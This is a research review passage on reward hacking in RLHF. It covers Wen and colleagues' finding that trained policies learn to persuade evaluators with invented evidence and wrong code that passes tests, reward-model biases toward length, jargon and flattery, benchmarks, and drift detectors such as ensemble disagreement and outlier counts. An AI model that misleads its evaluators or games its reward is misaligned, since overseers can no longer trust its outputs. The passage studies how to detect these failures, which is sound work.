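If a policy learns to persuade people, human judgment may no longer reveal the drift. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people evaluate answers from models before and after PPO training. For reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long story was correct. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The training reward came from a general reward model, a reward model specific to the reading task, or, for programming, the two simplest tests for each problem.

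| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last two columns cover only problems that both the starting model and the trained policy got wrong, so they compare how convincing the errors were. On the reading task, evaluators found the trained policies' invented evidence more believable. On the programming task, the policies wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

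Other researchers later examined the code and found that the reward model and the policy both lacked essential information in the two reading experiments. The reward model scored each answer and its supporting argument without seeing the story, so it couldn't check them. The policy saw only the beginning of the story, which, according to GPT-4o, was too little to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. A policy trained under these conditions can still learn to write more convincing answers, but it can hardly learn to get more of them right.

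These critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model. With the original settings, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. Then they gave both models the full story, used a newer language model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the decline in accuracy also depended on the model or the prompts.

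The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since people with little time cannot check long articles either. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. The study is still good evidence that a policy can learn to persuade when neither it nor its judge can check the facts, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally provide the text.

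*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) interprets the result as a sudden jump from a faithful style to a persuasive one. In its theory, when several responses tie for the highest reward, a tiny change in the reward can decide which of them the best policy gives. But the theory describes how the best policy depends on the reward, not how a policy changes between training steps. Wen and colleagues measured only the start and end of training, so their data fit a gradual change equally well. Xu also proves that rewarding randomness in the policy removes these jumps, and the KL penalty should have a similar effect. With β = 0.05, adding 0.01 to one response's reward multiplies its odds by only 1.22.

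Several simple checks would have exposed the problem in the reading experiments. Measuring accuracy on questions with known answers would have shown that the policy wasn't improving. Before training, a developer could have tested whether the reward model scored arguments for correct answers above arguments for wrong ones. Counting how often the models answered A or B would also have helped, because in the critics' reruns with the original settings, the trained policies chose the same letter in about 98% of their answers, and the supervised starting model had already chosen B in 88.5%.

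Wen and colleagues tried a more sophisticated detector called a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had an AUROC of 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but did little better than guessing on the policy trained with RLHF. As with the image detectors tuned on house numbers, success on a known kind of failure was a poor guide to performance on an unfamiliar one.

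### Words that nobody put on a list

In 2024 Tom Juzek and Zina Ward investigated why language models overuse words such as "delve". They identified 21 words that probably became more common in scientific abstracts because of language models. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data caused the overuse. Their comparison of models suggested that human feedback might play a role, but an online experiment was inconclusive because participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

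Juzek and Ward found stronger evidence in a 2025 follow-up. They imitated the feedback procedure with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words. This supports the idea that raters' preferences contribute to the overuse, but doesn't show how quickly a word spreads during training.

A developer could test for a preference for "delve" by replacing it with a synonym and scoring both versions. But in 2022 few people would have thought to test that word, and nobody can write such pairs for every word in the language. Counting words in the policy's outputs doesn't require guessing which ones to test. Suppose a word appears in 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's responses, so its expected count in a batch of 2,000 new responses is 2. If the developer checks 20,000 different words and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the alarm for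 this word should go off when it appears in 12 responses. A sixfold increase would therefore be enough, whether the word was "delve" or one of the creature words that later spread in ChatGPT's answers.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models with pairs of answers designed to differ in only one feature, which was length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Each feature was tested with 100 questions. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. These two rewrites formed the pair, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

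The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

The jargon result shows why the preference labels alone can mislead. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response contained it. Jargon may often accompany better answers, so a reward model can learn to score it higher even though people dislike it when the responses are otherwise the same.

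Whether the reward models were biased toward lists depends on the standard used. They chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, a severe bias by the standard of Zhang and colleagues, who expect 50%. But people chose it about as often, so the models showed almost no bias relative to human preferences. Distance from 50% is the better guide to which way the outputs will drift, because a policy that optimizes the reward will amplify even a preference that people share. The comparison with people helps determine whether anyone would object.

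People chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. However, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with about 50% if both had chosen at random. A developer who looked only at the overall rates would miss this disagreement and conclude that the reward models were fine.

AI judges were much worse, choosing the agreeable version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A developer who used one to compare checkpoints could easily mistake growing flattery for improvement.

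Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the altered response lost, using 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, though those increases could be due to chance. The researchers trained no policies, so the study doesn't show whether these corrections would reduce drift. The best evidence that such pairs can predict drift comes from the formatting experiments, in which the reward model preferred bold text and lists before policy training and the policies then used more of both.

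The table applies the same approach to the habits in this section. Except for the formatting tests, its entries are judgments about tests that nobody ran before the training in question.

| Habit | Suitable pair | Would it have given a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text and lists | The same response with and without formatting | Yes, as in the runs of Zhang and colleagues |
| Excessive hedging | A clear-cut question answered with and without hedges | Probably |
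| Overconfidence | A question the model can't answer reliably, with and without hedges | Probably |
| Flattery | The same answer with and without agreement | Partly, since people often prefer flattery too |
| Convincing wrong answers | Arguments for the right and wrong answers, which differ in many ways | Not from pairs that change a single feature |
| Overused words | The same text with a synonym | Only for words already under suspicion |

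Correcting the listed features can also make an unlisted one worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to remove several known biases, which did not include formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. A developer who retested only the targeted biases would have seen an improvement and missed the stronger preference for lists.

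## Fixed shifted test sets for reward models, 2023 to 2026

Pairs that differ in a single feature can reveal only the biases that somebody thought to test for. Larger test sets cover many subjects, formats and kinds of error, and developers use them to choose a reward model before training a policy. This makes sense only if a reward model's scores on these sets predict how well the policy will perform.

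### Translated summaries and scrambled words

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of reward models on unfamiliar text in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested an open reward model on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. To shift the data, they machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, then averaged the results over the three languages.

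| Posts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

A reward model's scores for two summaries imply a probability that its choice between them is right. If it is 80% confident in each of 100 choices, about 80 of them should be right. The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over bands of choices with similar confidence. Translating the posts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2 points, while translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6 points and also made the model more overconfident.

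The researchers then inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with a probability they could raise in steps. Moderate changes to the summaries lowered accuracy faster than confidence. Heavy changes lowered confidence too, and calibration became better than on unaltered text. Even completely random posts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, so the reward model apparently judged the summaries mostly without using the posts.

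Reinforcement learning keeps the prompts the same and changes the responses, slightly at first, and this reward model was overconfident on slightly changed responses. But optimization changes responses differently from translation or random word changes, and LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that random word changes do not represent any real-world shift. Translation and word changes are made without regard to the reward, so the reward model may overrate or underrate the altered text, whereas training favors the responses it overrates. Suppose 100 unfamiliar responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring response would be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, while one picked at random would be overrated by zero.

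The same difference undermines the detector that the researchers proposed. They adapted a measure called the energy score from image classification, where a higher value means less familiar data:

energy = −log(exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

The energy-based detector had an AUROC of 73% for translated summaries, 63% for translated posts and 77% when both were translated. But the energy falls whenever the reward model's scores rise. A pair with scores of 1 and 0 has an energy of −1.3, while a pair with scores of 3 and 2 has an energy of −3.3. Policy training raises the scores, so this detector would rate the responses as more and more familiar, whether or not the policy was exploiting the reward model.

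### What the benchmarks contain

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each of its 2,985 main comparisons has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The reward model has to score the better response higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Older preference test sets had an accuracy ceiling of 60% to 70% because annotators disagreed. RewardBench therefore uses pairs whose difference people can verify, such as correct code and code with a bug. Its four sections cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

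Many of the ordinary chat pairs compare a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, for example GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller Alpaca. The top open reward model in the original results scored 96.9% on the ordinary chat section and 76.8% on the harder chat section, where the worse response may look polished but answer a slightly different question. Pairs of strong and weak models are a poor imitation of policy training, in which all the responses to a prompt come from the same model.

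*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by having GPT-4o write both responses in most pairs, with an error in one of them. The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each response comes in a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with markdown formatting. Comparing every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups. The last column of the table shows how a reward model that scored responses only on style would perform.

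| Group | Style of the correct response | Accuracy if only style counts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | More elaborate than the wrong one | 100% |
| Normal | The same as the wrong one | 50% |
| Hard | Plainer than the wrong one | 0% |

One of the best reward models in the study, from the Skywork series, averaged 70.1% across all three groups. On the hard group, where the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one, it scored only 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

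In one example from the paper, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced superposition with entanglement. A longer version of the wrong explanation got 4.66. By the formula of Rafailov and colleagues, the best policy at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the long wrong answer against the correct one by exp(0.18/0.05), or about 37.

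Policies have drifted most often in length and formatting, so low accuracy on the hard group is a plausible warning of drift before training. It would not have revealed "thoghtwise" or any other habit outside the benchmark's three styles.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the comparisons harder. The reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that developers have already trained on them. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

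Five of RewardBench 2's six domains test whether a reward model can recognize a better response. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Ties is the most relevant domain to drift, because an arbitrary preference among equally good answers is enough to keep shifting a policy's outputs. But it has only 102 prompts, and a reward model can pass while still scoring "red" slightly above "green".

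### How well the scores predict the trained policy

The first studies of this question gave mixed results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used reward models to pick the best of 32 responses. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to pick better responses, but those with similar accuracy picked responses of varying quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, of several statistics, accuracy best predicted people's votes on the tuned language models. A reward model's low-end scores seemed to predict the votes better than its average score did. The paper's explanation is that a policy can exploit weakness in any one domain.

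Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test with 113 reward models, using each to choose among 16 responses per prompt on seven benchmarks. They also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models, with three runs for each combination, and measured the improvement with a separate gold reward model. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write an explanation before giving a verdict, and compared accuracy with a stricter score that also checks the explanation.

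| Study | Score tested | Use of the reward model | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Shang and colleagues | Accuracy on training prompts | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy on three benchmarks | RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *R-Align* | HelpSteer3, with explanations checked | RLHF | 0.95 |

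A score with a correlation of 0.87 accounts for 76% of the variation (the correlation squared), and one with a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16%. The low figures are imprecise because, with 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. In *R-Align*, the plain accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. Still, Shang and colleagues saw similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used different prompts or changed the gold model.

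Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments support the same conclusion. Policies were poor when the reward model's benchmark score was very low, but about equally good for scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they had started from a different language model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a good reward model rather than simply using the one at the top of the leaderboard.

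The contrast with best-of-n is probably due in part to how far each method moves from the starting model. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence from that model of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, while a PPO run can reach many times that. The benchmark scores predicted well close to the starting model but poorly farther away. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since PPO also depends on many settings that best-of-n doesn't have.

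The PPO results also provide little evidence about drift, because Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model across various settings. A run that peaked early and then collapsed could therefore get the same result as one that improved steadily.

Shang and colleagues argue that another reason accuracy predicts so poorly is that some errors help training. In a small simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre response was initially much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled there. When the researchers changed the mediocre response's reward to −1, which an accuracy test would count as an error, the policy moved directly to the best response.

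They used this theory to build a better test, which ignores a mistake if the worse response still scores below the policy's average reward, because such a response is unlikely to gain probability. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the results better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. They calculated it for the policies as they were before training. It would be a bad monitor later in training, because the policy's average reward rises and the test would ignore more and more mistakes.

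### Two reward models that tie on familiar data

A shifted test set is most useful when familiar data can't distinguish two reward models. One example is the comparison in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) between a standard reward model and InfoRM, both trained from Llama2-7B. InfoRM compresses its internal representation of each response to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences.

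| Test set | Standard reward model | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful (familiar) | 73.62% | 73.72% |
| RewardBench (shifted) | 64.90% | 68.70% |

GPT-4 consistently chose the responses of policies trained with InfoRM over those of policies trained with the other reward model, and the InfoRM policies were less prone to exploit their reward model. The familiar test set alone would have given a developer no reason to pick one reward model over the other, but InfoRM scored higher on RewardBench.

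This is a correct ranking of only one pair, which would happen half the time by chance. InfoRM also differs from the standard model in design, so the better policies may result partly from properties that RewardBench does not measure.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces, which score a response by how much more probable it has become since the start of training. With Gemma-2B models trained on Anthropic's data, both kinds scored 70.8% on familiar comparisons. On five other datasets, the ordinary model averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%.

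They did not train policies with that pair, but they did use two rounds of DPO to train policies with a pair of reward models trained on another dataset, UltraFeedback. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the implicit one. The ordinary model had also scored higher on shifted data (65.6% to 62.0%), but this time it was ahead on familiar data too (77.5% to 74.8%), so the familiar test set would have been enough to choose it.

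For a third pair of reward models, both trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the ranking depended on the choice of shifted test set. The ordinary model averaged 62.2% on the five other datasets, compared with 59.2% for the implicit one, but on RewardBench the implicit model led by 60.1% to 56.3%. Nobody trained policies with either model, so it is impossible to say which ranking was right.

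A shifted set is therefore reasonable for rejecting a bad reward model but weak for choosing between two decent ones. It can't show when during training trouble starts, because a frozen reward model's score on it never changes. A developer who knew that the standard reward model scored 64.90% could have expected trouble, but could not have known whether it would start at step 50 or step 500. Miao and colleagues propose a separate measure for monitoring a run, which counts outliers among the policy's responses.

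### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that a reward model's accuracy falls as the policy changes, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training responses. They called a new response unsupported if it contained a token that this model classed as impossible at that point. They then collected the responses from a whole RLHF run, paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and compared the reward model's choices with those of a gold model.

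The reward model was right on 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on its ordinary test set. It was right on only 58.10% of the pairs with unsupported responses, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. If accuracy within each kind stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall from 74% when 10% of the responses were unsupported to 67% at 50% and 60% at 90%.

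Some of the drop may occur because responses from a trained policy can be harder to rank than those from a supervised model, as Stiennon and colleagues found with human judges. The two percentages are also averages over the run, so they do not show when the reward model became unreliable. An unsupported response is not necessarily bad, since a policy may find a good answer that nobody wrote for the preference data.

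Shang and colleagues' theory suggests why such errors can matter late in a run even if they hardly matter at first. They prove that wrong rewards have little effect if the policy rarely produces the affected responses at the start of training, but the highest starting probability the guarantee allows shrinks exponentially with training time. An error too rare to appear in a test set drawn from the starting model may therefore fall outside the guarantee in a long training run.

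Ackermann and colleagues describe the problem as covariate shift, which means that the inputs change while the rule that people use to judge them stays the same. When they retrained the reward model, they based the weight of each labelled pair on this ratio:

weight = (policy's probability of A × its probability of B) / (starting model's probability of A × its probability of B)

In principle, a developer could also use these weights to update a fixed test set by counting each pair in proportion to its weight. Accuracy would then change during the run without any new labels.

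This reweighting works only while the policy is close to the starting model, because a few pairs soon carry nearly all the weight as the policy moves away. In the length example from the first section, where a bell curve moves without changing its spread, the effective number of test pairs equals the real number multiplied by exp(−4 × KL divergence). A set of 10,000 pairs would be equivalent to about 1,350 at a KL divergence of 0.5, about 180 at 1, and about 3 at 2.

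The retraining experiments had the same difficulty. To stop the weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more probable got only 1.4% more weight. The weights were so nearly equal that the method can hardly have worked mainly by steering the reward model towards the policy's current responses. Resetting the penalty explains part of the improvement, and training a new reward model may explain some of the rest, since it might not share the old one's quirks.

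### Renewing the comparisons

Developers can replace an old test set with new data. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta repeatedly collected human comparisons of responses from its latest chat model, as Bai and colleagues had done at Anthropic. If a developer sets aside part of each new batch before retraining the reward model, it can use that part to test the old reward model on the current policy's responses.

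Such a test requires relatively few new comparisons. Suppose a reward model's accuracy on the starting model's responses is 70%, measured on a large sample. To detect a fall to 65% at three standard errors, the developer needs about 820 new comparisons. That is about 40 hours of work at three minutes each, or nearly 140 at ten minutes each. The hours double if two people judge every pair to check whether the pairs have become harder. Ten such tests would use about 8,200 comparisons, far fewer than the 44,000 used to train each reward model in the controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues.

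Delay is the bigger problem, because a run of a few hundred updates can finish long before a weekly batch of judgments arrives. Even if the developer pauses training until the results are in, they can discover a decline almost a full round after it starts, or later if it is too small to detect at first.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run in which the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, rather than from a learned reward model. The policy trained on medical questions while the researchers tracked its gold score on a different and harder set, HealthBench-Hard. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. With tests every 200 steps, the first test after the peak would have come at step 400, about 160 steps late. Tests every 50 steps could have caught the decline at step 250 at the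 earliest, but a fall of about 3 points over 360 steps would probably have taken much longer to confirm. In a second run, on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak, which a developer would have noticed far sooner.

The questions in that test can stay fixed for the whole run. It has an alarm time because the policy answers them again at each checkpoint and something other than the training reward scores the answers.

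Collecting new comparisons does not help with errors that the labelers share. Suppose labelers choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, and the reward model always does. Its accuracy on such pairs will stay at 60% in every batch, however common flattery becomes. Retraining on the new batches would teach the next reward model the same preference. A developer who suspects such a bias needs different judges for at least some of the pairs, such as specialists who can check the facts, or people with enough time to notice that a pleasing answer is wrong.

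## Detectors run on the policy's outputs during training, 2023 to 2025

New human judgments often arrive too late, so from 2023 onwards researchers tested detectors that don't need them and can check the policy's responses at every checkpoint. Some detectors compare the scores of different reward models, while others measure how far the responses have moved from the starting model's.

### Disagreement among reward models

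Reward models trained on the same comparisons should give similar scores to responses like those in the comparisons, but they may disagree on unfamiliar responses because the data doesn't determine the right scores for them. A developer can calculate the standard deviation of the reward models' scores for each response, average it over a batch, and raise an alarm when the average is well above its value for the starting model's responses.

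In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and in some runs they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among people.

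They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The scores in this table are invented, and the last column shows the average minus half the variance.

| Response | Five scores | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
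| One that exploits a quirk of the first model | 5.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| The sound answer with padding | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The first two responses score the same under the average, but the second scores lower under the other two rules. The padded answer scores highest under all three, and its standard deviation doesn't indicate a problem.

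In PPO training, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. During training, the variance rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the average of noisy-label reward models. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%.

Variance rose only slightly when training penalized it, which is good for the policy but makes variance less useful as a warning. Without a KL penalty, some overoptimization remained even with the variance penalty, and a developer monitoring variance would have seen little of it. A policy trained against a detector learns to avoid triggering it, whether or not its responses are sound, so the developer needs at least one measure that is not used in the reward.

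The alarm threshold also has to be relative, because reward models trained on noisy labels disagreed much more from the first step than those trained on clean labels. A fixed threshold suited to one ensemble could set off the alarm immediately with another. These results describe the rise in disagreement over a whole run, but don't show whether it came before or after the peak in gold reward, so the verdict on its timing is *cannot be told from published data*.

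Raw scores from different reward models are also hard to compare because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore add any constant to all its scores for that prompt without changing its predictions. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2 and another scores them 6 and 7, they have identical preferences, yet the standard deviation across the models is 2.5 for each answer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) largely prevented such shifts by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A developer whose reward models are already trained could instead take each one's score for the starting model's response and subtract it from that reward model's other scores for the same prompt.

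### How agreement changes during a run

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined why the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On Reddit summaries similar to their training data, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so accuracy on an ordinary test set would barely have distinguished them. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

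The researchers then sampled five of the policy's summaries for each post in a validation set, every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as the policy changed during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower between reward models from different pretraining runs. Because the checks were 2,000 steps apart, they could not have raised an alarm before step 2,000.

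Agreement between reward models can fall even if the models haven't become less reliable, because a trained policy often writes more uniform responses, and small differences are harder to rank. Suppose each reward model's score is true quality plus an independent error half as large as the usual spread in quality. Two such models have a correlation of 0.8. If the five responses become half as varied in quality and the errors stay the same, the correlation drops to 0.5. The standard deviation of the models' scores for the same response wouldn't change, so tracking both measures would help a developer identify the cause.

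In the T5 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models with the same pretraining seed scored one another's favorite responses higher than reward models with different seeds did. The held-out reward models that Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic shared their pretraining data with the models used for training, so the gap the team measured may understate the exploitation. A developer choosing a held-out reward model should prefer one built on a different base model.

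Disagreement between reward models can also help before the main run begins. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes training a policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another does not, then adding them to the preference data as losing examples. This uses disagreement to correct errors as well as detect them, but only errors that the second reward model doesn't make.

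### Errors that every reward model makes

Ensembles in the T5 experiments did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. Ensembles still did not stop reward exploitation. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, presumably because shorter summaries contain fewer mistakes. Policies trained for overall summary quality became too wordy, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every reward model gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user.

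Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization in some settings. The results probably differ because the labels did. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold reward model and flipped some at random. Random errors push different reward models in different directions, so an ensemble handles them well. And if the gold model favored long answers, the experiment would have counted long answers as better. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for summaries and dialogue, where people's habits can lead every model in the ensemble to make the same mistake.

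A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let each reward model's error have a variance of 1, with a share s common to all of them. The variance across the ensemble reflects only the remaining 1 − s, and the average of k models still has an error variance of

s + (1 − s)/k

Averaging five reward models whose errors are fully independent leaves 20% of a single model's error variance. If the models share half of that variance, averaging leaves 60%, and if they share 90%, it leaves 92%. Adding more models cannot reduce the remaining variance below the shared portion. Coste and colleagues found little difference between ensembles of four and five models.

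Reward models probably share a preference for length and lists. Most of those in the earlier studies of length and formatting did, although they differed in much more than their random seeds. As a policy pads its answers further, all the scores can rise together while their standard deviation stays the same. Disagreement between reward models is better for detecting quirks of a single model, as "thoghtwise" probably was.

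### Outliers inside a reward model

Miao and colleagues' detector uses the internal representation from which their InfoRM reward model calculates its score, rather than the score itself. It counts the policy's responses that lie far from the starting model's in that representation.

An ordinary reward model turns thousands of internal numbers into one score. InfoRM first compresses them into a much shorter list, typically of 128 numbers, and adds random noise to each. Its training maximises roughly this quantity:

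log-probability of people's choices − β × KL(noisy numbers, standard bell curves)

The KL term penalizes information carried from the response to the score, and is separate from the KL divergence between policies. A number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response carries no information and adds no penalty. If InfoRM gives one response a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on some number, the KL term for that number is about 2.3, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.23. Training will keep the distinction only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh this penalty. The narrow channel between the response and the score is called an information bottleneck.

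InfoRM's bottleneck retains a feature of responses if it helps predict people's choices, and in most preference data length helps. Still, policies trained with InfoRM wrote considerably shorter responses than those trained with an ordinary reward model, so the bottleneck's penalty seems to weaken the preference for length.

The detector first computes the mean and covariance of the compressed representations of responses collected from the starting model. For each of the policy's responses, it then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean. The earlier image detectors used the same distance, but with one center for each class instead of a single center.

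If the starting model's representations follow bell curves, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent draws from a standard bell curve. With 128 numbers, the sum averages 128 and exceeds about 168 only 1% of the time. A response beyond that point has a p-value below 0.01, and the detector counts it as an outlier. The share of responses that are outliers is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

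MOP should therefore start at about 1%, but two adjustments in the method could change this. The first remaps the representations to make exploited responses stand out. The second discards reference responses far from the center so that the rest fit a bell curve better. This makes the reference look less spread out than it is, so more than 1% of ordinary responses might count as outliers. A developer should use the MOP of a fresh batch from the starting model as the baseline.

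### A sharp rise can come from steady drift

Miao and colleagues tracked MOP while training Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, measuring it on responses to prompts from AlpacaFarm, Anthropic-Helpful and Anthropic-Harmless. With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. The policies' win rate against the starting model, judged by GPT-4, also fell markedly late in training. With InfoRM as the training reward, MOP stayed low and the win rate held up on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, but the win rate still declined somewhat on Anthropic-Harmless.

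The two signals broadly match. The study does not establish whether MOP rose before the win rate began to fall, which a developer would need to know. The verdict for these runs is again *cannot be told from published data*.

MOP can rise sharply even when the policy changes gradually. Suppose all the policy's responses shift together, at a constant rate, in one direction of a 128-dimensional representation. This table gives the size of the shift as a number of standard deviations of the starting model's responses.

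| Shift | Share of responses counted as outliers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | 86% |
| 10 | 99% |

MOP hardly changes at first and then climbs steeply, although the policy moves at a constant speed. Random variation in the other 127 numbers hides the early movement. With 1,000 responses, an alarm set three standard errors above 1% would go off when MOP reached about 2%, at a shift of two standard deviations. A test of the average representation of the same responses would detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation about 84% of the time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

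So MOP has the weakness of any score that judges responses one at a time. It is better at catching a few responses that have gone badly wrong, and the exploited responses looked like that in the researchers' plots. The ordinary responses from the trained policies stayed close to the starting model's, so the example probably doesn't describe those runs exactly. A developer could calculate both measures from the same representations with almost no extra computation.

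An earlier version of the detector suggests roughly when the outliers appeared in one run. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) grouped the policy's responses into clusters and measured the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest response from the starting model. It then multiplied each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and added up the results. On Anthropic-Helpful, this sum, called the cluster separation index, jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Clustering may exaggerate how sudden the change was, because the index can jump when the algorithm first treats a group of unusual responses as separate.

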